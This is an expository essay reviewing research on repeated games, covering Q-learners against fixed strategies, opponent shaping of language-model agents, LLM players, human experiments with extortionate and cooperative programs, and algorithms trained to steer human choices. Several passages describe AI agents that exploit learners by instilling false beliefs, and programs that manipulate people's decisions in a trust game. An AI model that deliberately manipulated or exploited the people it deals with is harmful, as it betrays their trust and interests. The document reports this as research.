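Computer scientists ran into the same issue when they began building programs that learn to play games. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001), Littman and Stone were interested in auctions for radio frequencies, where bidders are not allowed to talk to one another but can threaten retaliation through their bids. They ran two fixed strategies against programs that use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error.

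A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth. After every round, it moves the estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the sum of the payoff it received and a discounted value for the future. It takes the action with the highest estimate nine times in ten and a random one otherwise, to keep exploring. Littman and Stone used two versions. Q₀ keeps one estimate for each action and stores nothing else. Q₁ also stores its own previous move and keeps a separate set of estimates for each possible previous move.

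The fixed strategies were:

- Bully, which always takes the single action that pays best if the opponent best-responds to it;
- Godfather, which starts with its half of a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels, continues as long as the opponent plays the other half, and otherwise holds the opponent to its security level for the next round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully always defects and Godfather is Tit for Tat. In Chicken, Bully always goes straight. Both drivers get 3 if they swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Littman and Stone also used two games, "deadlock" and "assurance", in which cooperating is less of a problem. In deadlock, cooperating is always the better action, and in assurance it is better only if the other player is likely to cooperate too. In all four games, each player gets 3 when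 both cooperate. Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, and the scores are averages over the last 5,000 rounds and 100 repetitions.

| Game | Bully against either learner | Godfather against Q₀ | Godfather against Q₁ | Q₀ against Q₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2.95 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.80 |
| Assurance | 2.85 | 1.39 | 2.81 | 1.43 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 1.38 | 2.95 | 1.18 |
| Chicken | 3.37 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.45 |

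In Chicken, Bully gets slightly less than the leader payoff of 3.5 because the learner sometimes moves at random. The learner swerves and averages about 1.48. No other strategy in the experiment did as well in that game, and Bully is about as simple as a program can be. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully can't give the learner a reason to cooperate, and it gets almost nothing.

Godfather needs an opponent that can connect a punishment with the defection that caused it. Q₀ cannot, because it has forgotten its own move by the time the punishment arrives. Q₁ remembers that one move and learns to cooperate. This is what we would expect from Schelling's remark about threats. In this case the cleverer learner also gains, since Tit for Tat gives both players the same long-run average and two Q₁ learners playing each other averaged only 1.20.

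Littman and Stone concluded that an agent facing a best-responding opponent should look for ways to play Bully or Godfather, and that an agent facing a leader may gain by convincing it that threats would be wasted. They also noted that leaders do badly together, since two Bullies in Chicken crash every time, although two Godfathers cooperate.

They were too cautious about the prisoner's dilemma, though. They suggested that Tit for Tat might be the best a player can reasonably hope for, since one could hardly imagine an opponent repeatedly accepting a payoff of 0. But a best-responding opponent of the five-state machine accepts 0 in every other round.

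### Where the learning rule decides the outcome

The difference between Q₀ and Q₁ matters for extortion too. Suppose an opponent always defects against the extortion program with χ = 3, so that both get 1 per round. If the opponent cooperates once, it gets 0 instead of 1 in that round. The program then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26. If it does, the opponent, which has gone back to defecting, gets 5, or 4 more than usual. After each such round, the program cooperates again with probability 1/2. By cooperating once, the opponent loses 1 point and gains an average of 28/13, or about 2.15 points, in later rounds.

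An opponent that adjusts its strategy by comparing long-run averages, as Press and Dyson's did, will notice this and start to cooperate. A learner like Q₀ would instead credit defection, because it got 0 in the round in which it cooperated and got 5 only in rounds in which it defected. It would probably go on defecting, and the extortion program would earn little more than 1.

Under Press and Dyson's formula, the first step towards cooperation is unprofitable if the payoff for mutual defection is more than half the sum of the highest and lowest payoffs, which here means above 2.5. A player that starts by always defecting and changes strategy only in small improving steps could then keep defecting, even though full cooperation would give it a higher payoff.

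Simulations like these can show that a given learner gives in to a given program, and experimenters can find out why by changing one part at a time, but the simulations cannot show how often real opponents learn that way. Results also depend on which strategies the experimenter includes. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, criticised the literature for relying on small, somewhat arbitrary sets of opponents. They ran 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that does well across the different kinds of tournament.

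### Programs that train their opponents

Littman and Stone mentioned that a player might do better against Q₀ than Tit for Tat does by teaching Q₀ to cooperate, exploiting it for a while, and then teaching it again. They added that this would take detailed knowledge of Q₀'s update rule and settings. Later researchers automated this idea and called it opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) summarises its history. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, in which each agent considers how its move will change the opponent's next update. Two LOLA agents can arrive at Tit for Tat, but the method looks only one update ahead and assumes that an agent knows its opponent's learning rule. A 2022 method, M-FOS, dropped that assumption by treating a long series of the opponent's updates as a single game. In 2024 SHAPER simplified M-FOS into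 one neural network that keeps its memory from game to game.

Garcia Segura and colleagues applied the approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each chose its move by producing a single letter. The ordinary learner saw the last round and updated after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only once every five games, and it also saw a running count of every outcome so far. After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

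| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The result in Chicken is what commitment theory predicts. The shaper reduced its swerving early in training, and the learner got the lower payoff. Two ordinary learners also ended up with one driver swerving and one going straight, but which one swerved varied from run to run.

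In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper took more than any extortion strategy could have, as Garcia Segura and colleagues point out. A player who best-responds never accepts less than its security level, which is 1 here, but the learner got 0.10 because it had learned something false. During training, the shaper at first cooperated often, then reduced its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally withdrew almost all of it. The learner's training rule never caught up with these changes. The same thing happened whether the learner began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shaper averaged at least 3.95 in each case.

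In matching pennies the slower player, the shaper, won nearly every round, whereas Gilboa and Samet's weak player loses zero-sum games. The shaper changes slowly, but it is not weak in their sense, because it has more information than its opponent and trains on the opponent's whole course of learning. An ordinary learner given a summary of the current game did not become a successful shaper, so the extra information alone does not explain the advantage.

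Shaping can also help both sides. In a stag hunt, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners ended up not cooperating, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. The experiments used one small model, two actions and no conversation between the players. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be harder to shape.

Their learner changed between games, through further training. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that adapt within a single game, without changes to their networks. The agents were small neural networks that played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and saw the whole history. Each player got 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator got −1.

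Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against thousands of randomly generated programs with one-round memories. The agent had to infer from the play which program it faced, and it learned to find a good response within the game. That makes it a small practical version of Gilboa and Samet's strong player. Weis and colleagues then stopped training this agent, which still adapted within each game, and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by making cooperation profitable for it while keeping the larger share.

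How much the extorter gained depended on the training method. With a method that Weis and colleagues designed, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game, the extorter averaged about 0.9, slightly less than the payoff for mutual cooperation. With A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, it averaged about 1.25, compared with a leader payoff of 1.5. Weis and colleagues suggest that either their method had produced an adapting agent that was harder to exploit, or A2C had found a better way to exploit one.

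Two five-state machines defect forever when they meet, but pairs of these extorters did not. They could still adapt within a game, so each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, and further training strengthened the effect. With A2C, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. When Weis and colleagues trained new agents against a mixture of other learners and random programs, the agents also ended up cooperating. Agents that were told at the outset whom they were facing, or that never met the random programs, ended up defecting against each other because they had no reason to learn to adapt during play. In these experiments, the willingness to adapt made cooperation possible.

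### Language models in repeated games

A language model can enter a repeated game as the designer of a fixed program or as a player that decides afresh each round. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) studies models as designers. The models are prompted to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and then write a strategy in plain language. Each strategy is converted into Python code, which plays every other entry for 1,000 rounds, and the model cannot adapt once a match begins. In some matches, each move has a 10% chance of being flipped. Ben-Porath proposed this arrangement, in which a capable player acts through a limited device, for finite automata.

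Most other experiments have the model choose each move. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) runs tournaments in which the models know the payoffs and the chance that the game will end, and write out a reason for each move. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered models in a tournament against classical fixed strategies, playing every match 20 times. Some matches lasted 50 rounds. Others had a 5% chance of ending after each round, so they lasted 20 rounds on average. The models won more matches, and by larger margins, as the number of rounds increased. This pattern is weak evidence that the models were learning how their opponents played, because a margin in total points also grows with the length of the match if the lead per round stays constant. The wording of the prompt also strongly influenced how the models played.

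*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models by playing them against the same fixed opponents, so differences in the results come from the models. As the title indicates, models from different companies and generations have become alike in competitive games but still differ in how much they cooperate. The prompt stated that each match lasted 10 rounds, so any cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma departs from the standard theory.

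Short matches also limit extortion. By the bound derived above, the program with χ = 3 can miss its target relation by up to 26/*N* points a round, or 2.6 points in a match of 10 rounds and 0.26 in one of 100. Experiments of 10 or 20 rounds can show how a model behaves at the start of a relationship, but they provide little evidence about the long-run averages that Gilboa and Samet's theorem and the extortion formula both depend on.

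Some experiments put the rigid players inside a group. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) placed agents with a persistent inclination to defect among other language-model agents in a five-round prisoner's dilemma, with memory carried between rounds. Cooperation fell from 95.4% of moves to 83.0% when the agents ran on GPT-5.5, and from 77.9% to 65.4% on GLM-4.7. The gap lasted through all five rounds. These percentages include the persistent defectors, so their own moves account for part of the drop. The group's average payoff also fell.

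*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives the most direct look at how a model works out its opponent. The researchers needed access to the model's internal workings, so they used an open one, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It played against five fixed programs without being told the game's name or which program it faced. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers read off the probability it gave to the opponent being, for example, a program that always cooperates, and the probability that it would defect.

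The five programs include both grim trigger and the program that always cooperates, so no strategy is a best response to all of them. Only grim trigger and Tit for Tat react to what the model does, and the best response to either gives both players an equal share. A model that adapts perfectly would therefore never have to decide whether to accept less than its opponent.

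## People against fixed programs

Unlike Gilboa and Samet's strong player, people have limited time to learn, and they care about more than their payoffs. Experiments that pair a person with a fixed program show how much these differences matter. The experimenters know the program's rule, so they can calculate the best response and measure how far each person falls short of it. They can't do this when two people play each other, because nobody knows how either would have reacted to different moves.

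### Extortion over 60 rounds

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10, while a lone defector got €0.50 and a lone cooperator got nothing. These are Press and Dyson's payoffs at ten cents a point. The students knew they would play many rounds, but not how many, and the experimenters did not tell them whether the opponent was a person or a computer.

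Two of the programs were extortionate, with extortion factors of 3 ("strong") and 1.5 ("mild"). They opened with a defection and never cooperated after mutual defection. The other two were generous. They opened by cooperating, always cooperated again after mutual cooperation, and fell short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by 3 or 1.5 times as much as the student did. Against all four, a student earned the most by cooperating in every round.

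| Program | Students | Program's average if the student always cooperates | Program's actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.373 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.331 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.300 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.300 | €0.237 |

The extortion programs earned more than the students they played, as theory predicts. But they earned less than the generous programs, because students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against them, compared with 67.7% against the generous ones. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extortion programs, it rose from 30% to 40%, a change that could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortion program never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

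A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner lowered the program's average payoff by €0.029 a round and their own by €0.011. Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment. The program lost about 2.6 times as much as the student, which is close to the usual ratio in experiments where people can pay to fine one another. More than half of the participants wrote afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

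### Longer games against a known program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students at Zhejiang University. They used the strong extortion program and the strong generous program, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points that they converted into cash. Half the students played at least 60 rounds and half played at least 500. After that, each round had a 10% chance of being the last, and the students knew this. The researchers told half the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program, and the other half only that their opponent was fixed. The two programs, two game lengths and two descriptions of the opponent made eight groups of 32.

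| | Students who knew it was a program | Students who did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No clear difference | Generosity earned more |
| 500 rounds | Extortion earned more | Generosity earned more |

Extortion came out ahead in only one of the four comparisons, the one with 500 rounds and a known program. There the extortioner averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated about equally often with the extortioner (68%) and the generous program (65%). Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13 points, more than permanent mutual cooperation would have given it.

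The two experiments are consistent with each other. The students in Zhejiang who played 60 rounds without knowing that they faced a program behaved much like those in Germany, so the country and the participants do not explain the difference between the experiments' results. The amount at stake does not explain it either. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing about the program had as many points to gain from giving in as those who knew, but their cooperation with the extortioner fell over time.

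Longer games and knowing that the opponent is a program probably contribute in different ways. Both programs randomise, so students need many rounds to work out their rules and may not have learned after 60 that cooperating pays. Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge matters because people demand less fairness from a machine than from another person. Students who knew about the program were indeed more willing to cooperate right after it defected.

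One can also compare how much the students gave up by not cooperating in every round. Hilbe and colleagues report their students' total earnings, and the Zhejiang students' earnings can be estimated from the programs' scores using the payoff formulas.

| Experiment | Program | Student's average if always cooperating | Student's actual average | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues: 60 rounds, students not told | Extortion | 1.91 | 1.28 | 0.63 |
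| Hilbe and colleagues: 60 rounds, students not told | Generosity | 3.00 | 2.80 | 0.20 |
| Wang and colleagues: 500 rounds, students told | Extortion | 1.91 | 1.65 | 0.26 |
| Wang and colleagues: 500 rounds, students told | Generosity | 3.00 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

In the German experiment, students gave up three times as much against extortion as against generosity. In the long games against a known program, students gave up about the same amount against both, so most of the extra resistance to extortion disappeared. The remaining loss looks like ordinary exploration and error, which would lower a person's score against any program. Some students never became more cooperative, even over 500 rounds. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether these students had failed to see that cooperating would raise their scores or had refused on purpose.

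### Why people refuse

A student who withholds cooperation from an extortioner may be punishing it, but the same behaviour could come from habit. Suppose a student plays Tit for Tat with no wish to punish anyone. Against either generous program, both sides cooperate in every round. The strong extortioner opens with a defection, and the student copies it in round two. With probability 6/13 the program defects in that round as well, and both then defect permanently, since neither cooperates after mutual defection. Otherwise the program cooperates in round two, the student cooperates in round three while the program defects, and the same risk returns in round four. The pair usually reaches permanent defection within a few rounds.

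Many of the students played roughly like this. They cooperated 81% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Hilbe and colleagues argue that the students were not merely slow to learn, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives. That is a good argument against confusion, but it doesn't show whether the students reciprocated out of habit or wanted to punish.

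Students might also refuse in order to hold out for a better offer, but that is pointless against a program that cannot change. Wang and colleagues told some of their students both that the opponent was a machine and that its behaviour was fixed, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of a weaker concern for fairness from the effect of knowing that holding out is useless. In their discussion, they ask whether playing a computer is the same as playing a person who follows a fixed strategy, which is the most important comparison for a theory of commitment.

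Defecting does not always make a human extortioner cooperate more either. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which people played 49 rounds against one another, and in some treatments players could earn a €10 bonus for being more competitive. Players who behaved like extortioners met frequent defections and would have earned less than generous players without the bonus. But the bonus more than covered what the defections cost them, so they had little reason to change, and they cooperated no more in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30.

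People profit from extortion when the other side has a good reason to accept it. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace a co-player. Of the 29 players in this position, 13 became extortionate. These 13 earned 27.1 cents a round and their co-players earned 16.1, while the other 16 earned 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people often try to extort one another, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts made cooperation break down.

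People respond to incentives, but they do not simply maximise their payoffs. The owner of a program that will play against people therefore faces a different problem from Gilboa and Samet's weak player. Among the four programs in the German experiment, the one that left students the smallest share of the surplus earned the least. A person who doesn't know that the other side cannot change may reject a demand that an optimizer would accept.

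### Machines that cooperate and cannot retaliate

The opposite failure is a machine that is too easy to exploit. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which online workers played a game once, against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the first set, they told participants that the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans, and the AI chose as people had chosen in the same games.

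The clearest result came from a trust game with 403 participants. The first player can stop, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Among trusted second players, 75% chose the equal split when the first player was a person, compared with 34% when it was an AI.

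The participants did not mistrust the AI. Among second players, 79% expected a human partner to cooperate and 83% expected an AI partner to. First players trusted the AI about as often as they trusted people (78% and 74%). Participants cooperated less with the AI than with people only when they could profit from its cooperation.

| Game | Participants | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
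|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | part of 403 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |

The stag hunt helps to rule out another explanation, that people simply wanted to beat machines. In that game, a player who defects on a cooperator earns more than the cooperator but less than they would have by cooperating. If beating the machine were the motive, people would have defected there too, but the difference in the last row is small enough to be chance.

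In another experiment, with 326 participants, the first player could pass the decision to the second, who could end the game or pass it back at some risk and for no extra gain. If the second player passed it back, the first player chose between splitting four stars equally and keeping them all, with each star worth 50 cents. Among first players who got this choice, 43% shared with a person and 22% with an AI. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty if the other player was an AI.

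In these results, being predictably nice lowers an AI's payoff. An AI that trusts second players who behave like those in the experiment can expect 0.34 × 70, or about 24 points, which is less than the 30 it would get by stopping instead of trusting them. If the second players treated it as they treat other people, it would expect about 52 points. The extreme case is in the first row of the earlier table of best responses, where the machine that always cooperates averages 0.

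The games lasted a single round, so the AI could not retaliate, and the experiments cannot show whether people would exploit a machine that punishes them. In further sessions, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution. People still exploited it in the trust game, but the effect was weaker in Chicken, perhaps partly because people were more cautious overall during the pandemic, when these sessions took place.

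Willingness to exploit machines varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, with translated instructions and similar pay, and compared them with 604 participants from the American data. The Japanese participants cooperated with people and AI agents equally often, although the researchers had predicted that they would exploit the AI too, though possibly less. They also felt much the same about exploiting either, whereas the American participants felt bad about exploiting people but not machines.

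### Rules that yield and rules that copy

A program can also follow a fixed rule that reacts to its opponent. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had people play 40 rounds of a Cournot duopoly against such programs. In this market game, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls by one for every unit sold. If a person produces *q* and the program produces *r*, the person earns (108 − *q* − *r*) × *q*, as long as the price stays above zero. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 36 and earns 1,296. A firm that commits to 54 can expect its rival to produce 27, in which case the firm earns 1,458 and the rival earns 729.

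Dürsch and colleagues told participants that the other firm was a computer running a fixed algorithm, but not which algorithm. Of the 681 participants, 50 played in a laboratory for cash, and the rest played online for a place on a list of high scores. People produced more when no money was at stake, but in both settings they produced more than the computers, except against the imitation rule described below.

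One of the programs always gave the best response to the person's previous output, with a little random noise. It never looked ahead, and people quickly exploited this. One of the most successful participants produced 55 in every round, and the program settled close to 27. In effect, the person was playing a fixed strategy and the program was adapting to it.

Another participant found a better strategy than being rigid. They cycled through outputs of 108, 70, 54 and 42, with slight variations. The table shows how this works without the variations.

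| Person's output | Program's output | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

Flooding the market once drives the program out for a round, and the person then makes large profits while the program gradually returns. The person's profit averages 1,520, compared with 1,458 for producing 54 every time. The best possible cycle of whole-number quantities averages 1,522.

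People may have been bolder because they knew that the opponent was a machine. In a similar experiment, people playing each other produced about 9% less than the Nash equilibrium quantity. Against the programs, they produced 33% more than that quantity, or 17% more in the laboratory. The two experiments differed slightly in their prices and number of rounds, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

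One program, the imitator, was hard to exploit. In each round it copies the previous output of whichever firm earned more in the last round. People earned less than half as much against it as against the best-response program, and on average it earned more than its human opponents. Even the best participants earned less than the Nash equilibrium profit.

Both firms sell at the same price, so the one that produces more earns more, as long as the price covers costs. The imitating program copies the person's output if the person produces more, and keeps its lead if the person produces less. A person who tries to get ahead therefore drives both outputs up, and when each firm produces 54, neither earns anything. Both sides' profits fell over the 40 rounds. Some returning players did better by starting with low outputs, which the program would copy only if they earned more. Among returning players,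 16% tried this, compared with 1% of first-time players.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Once Beaten, Never Again*, studied a rule of this type called "imitate-if-better". The player copies the opponent's last action if it earned more than their own, and otherwise repeats their own. They proved that in symmetric two-player games with an exact potential, no opponent, however clever, can build a total lead over the imitator greater than the largest payoff difference possible in one round, no matter how long they play. A game has an exact potential if, whenever either player changes only their own action, their gain equals the change in a single function of the two actions.

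In Chicken, for example, suppose the imitator starts by swerving. If the other driver always swerves too, both get 3 a round. If the other driver goes straight once, they get 4 and the imitator gets 1, which puts them 3 points ahead. The imitator copies them and goes straight in every later round, because a driver who swerves never earns more than one who goes straight. The other driver's best response is then to swerve and get 1 a round while the imitator gets 4.

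The machine isn't connected, so, as with grim trigger, an opponent that tests it permanently loses the chance to earn 3 a round. In the prisoner's dilemma, an imitator also defects forever after its opponent defects once. The theorem limits how far the imitator can fall behind, but not how little it can earn.

Tit for Tat has the same protection. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, proved that even a very sophisticated opponent cannot beat it in a symmetric game if and only if the game has an exact potential. Such games include every symmetric game with two actions and standard examples of price competition. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Unbeatable imitation*, showed that an opponent can increase its lead over an imitator without limit only in games that resemble rock-paper-scissors. An imitator that has just lost with rock to paper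 plays paper next, so the opponent plays scissors, then rock, and so on, winning every round.

The imitator and the best-response program are equally predictable and simple. When an opponent becomes aggressive, the best-response program gives way, which makes aggression profitable, while the imitator becomes aggressive too.

### People and language models

A language model is not a fixed program, but it can play like one. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-4, now an old model, in games of ten rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, it played against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated after that. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that single defection. It defected in all ten rounds even when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate.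 It started cooperating again when they pointed out that other players sometimes make mistakes.

GPT-4 was also rigid in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Each gets 0 if they choose differently. If they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 and the other gets 7. People often take turns, which gives each an average of 8.5. Against a program that took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option in every round. The two matched only half the time, so GPT-4 averaged 5 and the program 3.5.

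Akata and colleagues call this a behavioural flaw, but whether it is one depends on the opponent. Against a player who best-responds, always choosing the preferred option is the ideal commitment, because the other player settles for 7 and the committed player gets 10. It fails against a player who keeps taking turns, because that player doesn't adapt either.

The researchers then paired GPT-4 with people in both games. They asked one version of the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. People coordinated and cooperated more successfully with this version than with the unmodified one, and more often believed that they were playing a person. If people had given in to the rigid, unmodified version, the two players would already have matched almost every time, leaving little to improve. So these participants did not fully adapt to it, although ten rounds left them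 little time to learn.

Results were different in a newer experiment, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The opponent was GPT-5.2 in three of the four treatments and another person in the fourth. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Players earned 30 each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 37 and a lone cooperator got 0. Participants facing GPT-5.2 either could not communicate with it, chatted with it before each game, or chatted with it before every round.

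GPT-5.2 was predictable. It opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten, and it rarely defected first with chat and almost never did without it. Of the strategies Anwar and Georgalos fitted to its moves, Tit for Tat described its play best in every treatment. GPT-5.2 punished defections for longer than people did.

With these payoffs, a person who always cooperates against Tit for Tat can expect 150 points, and one who always defects can expect 105. Yet without communication, people cooperated in only 49% of rounds, and many always defected. One conversation before the game raised the cooperation rate to 84%. Chatting before every round added less than a percentage point to that.

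Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation is enough because GPT-5.2 opens cooperatively, keeps to the rule it states and rarely defects first, so further conversations have few problems to fix. In games of about five rounds, people have almost no time to discover a strategy by testing it, but they can learn of the commitment from an announcement. They also have to believe the announcement, and GPT-5.2's behaviour in earlier games gave them reason to.

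The participants did not exploit GPT-5.2 more than they exploited people. With chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with it than with another person, although this gap had largely closed by the last three games. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. The difference from the trust game may be due to retaliation, repetition or the conversation, and the experiment does not separate the first two.

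The most common strategy with a human partner was Tit for Tat (40% of participants). With GPT-5.2, it was unconditional cooperation (40%, compared with 15% with a human partner), and Tit for Tat was not the best fit for anyone. These estimates are uncertain because cooperation was so common, and a person who would retaliate looks the same as one who wouldn't until their partner defects. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

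Like Tit for Tat, GPT-5.2 played for no more than an equal share, and people who could talk to it mostly went along. An equally predictable opponent that demanded a larger share would be a much harder test. The extortion experiments suggest that whether people went along would depend on how long the game lasted and whether they thought the machine could still change its strategy.

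## Predictable people against programs that adapt

When a person behaves predictably and a program adapts, the person is in the position of Gilboa and Samet's weak player. That position can be good, as it is for the five-state machine, or bad, as it is for a player who always cooperates. The outcome depends on whether the program's best response to the person's behaviour also suits the person.

### Steering people with a model of their choices

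Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that exploit habits. Training a program directly on people would take far too many rounds, so they worked in three steps:

1. They collected the choices of people who did a task under ordinary conditions, and fitted a small neural network that predicted each person's next choice.
2. They trained a second program against this network by trial and error, rewarding it whenever the network made the choices they wanted.
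3. They let the trained program loose on new people, whom they recruited online.

They did this for three tasks.

| Task | People in step 1 | People in step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time, against a baseline of 50% |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | People made 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
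| Trust game | 232 | 209 and 155 | One program raised its own earnings, and another narrowed the gap between the players |

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, the program decided which squares would pay, but it had to make each square pay exactly 25 times. It mostly placed the target square's smiley faces on rounds when the person was likely to choose that square, and the other square's on rounds when the person was unlikely to choose it. In simulations, some players went back to the target square after trying the other one without success. The program responded by making the other square pay just after they had left it.

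A person could have avoided this by ignoring the smiley faces. Someone who tossed a coin every time would, on average, choose the target square in half the rounds and get 25 smiley faces, whatever the program did. The program could steer people only because they responded to rewards, which is usually sensible.

The program also had to suit its opponent. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version on Q-learners, the kind of learning program that Littman and Stone used, and it got them to choose the target 73% of the time. In simulations, that version reached only 58% against the model of human choices, and the version for people reached only 55% against Q-learners. Unlike Gilboa and Samet's strong player, these programs relied heavily on earlier people's choices, although in the first and third tasks they also tracked the person they were facing.

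In the second task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The rare shape appeared in a tenth of the 350 rounds. The program could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about how the person was doing. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to get them wrong.

The trust game is closest to the repeated games in the theorem. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send any number of them to the program. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the program returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the total. The person gained from sending money only if the program returned more than a third of the tripled amount. People generally sent more after a generous repayment.

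Dezfouli and colleagues trained one program to earn as much as possible. It started with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone sent very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to send more. A second program, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, also succeeded, so the same method can help people as well as exploit them.

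A stricter rule could have protected the person. Suppose they send all 20 units each round until a repayment falls below half, then send nothing for the rest of the game. The program's most profitable response would be to return half for nine rounds and keep everything in the tenth. The person would then earn 270 units, compared with 200 for never sending anything. But training on a model of ordinary people would not prepare a program for such a rule, and ten rounds leave little time to learn it.

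### Later experiments

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes a competition to bias people's choices between two options as strongly as possible. Academic teams designed reward schedules, some from mathematical models of choice and others from qualitative psychological principles. According to *Behind RaCaS*, written by one of the teams, the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people who made 100 choices each. The team's algorithm got people to choose the target option 69.8% of the time, almost the same rate as Dezfouli and colleagues' program.

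RaCaS rewards one option in a gradually changing pattern that is easy to follow, while the other option has no such pattern. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision making* (2025) reports that people preferred the regular option two to one, even though choosing it was relatively disadvantageous. A fairly simple idea about people can work about as well as a trained neural network.

The RaCaS team, which started from a qualitative idea, says its entry beat every other in the competition, but Loewenstein reports in *Towards Choice Engineering* that quantitative models were the most effective. The claims may be about different categories, since the competition had both static and dynamic entries.

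Language models can adapt to a person during a conversation without a purpose-built model of human choice. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students finishing a negotiation course bargained with GPT-5, with course credit and a chance in a cash lottery as incentives. They negotiated the price of a property in 89 sessions and a job offer with several terms in 55. The researchers measured each side's share of the surplus, the value of a deal beyond what the two sides would get by walking away. They concluded that a leading agent did at least as well as trained students. They varied the agent's set-up and who spoke first, but not the students' strategies, so the experiment cannot show whether a student with a fixed demand would have done better.

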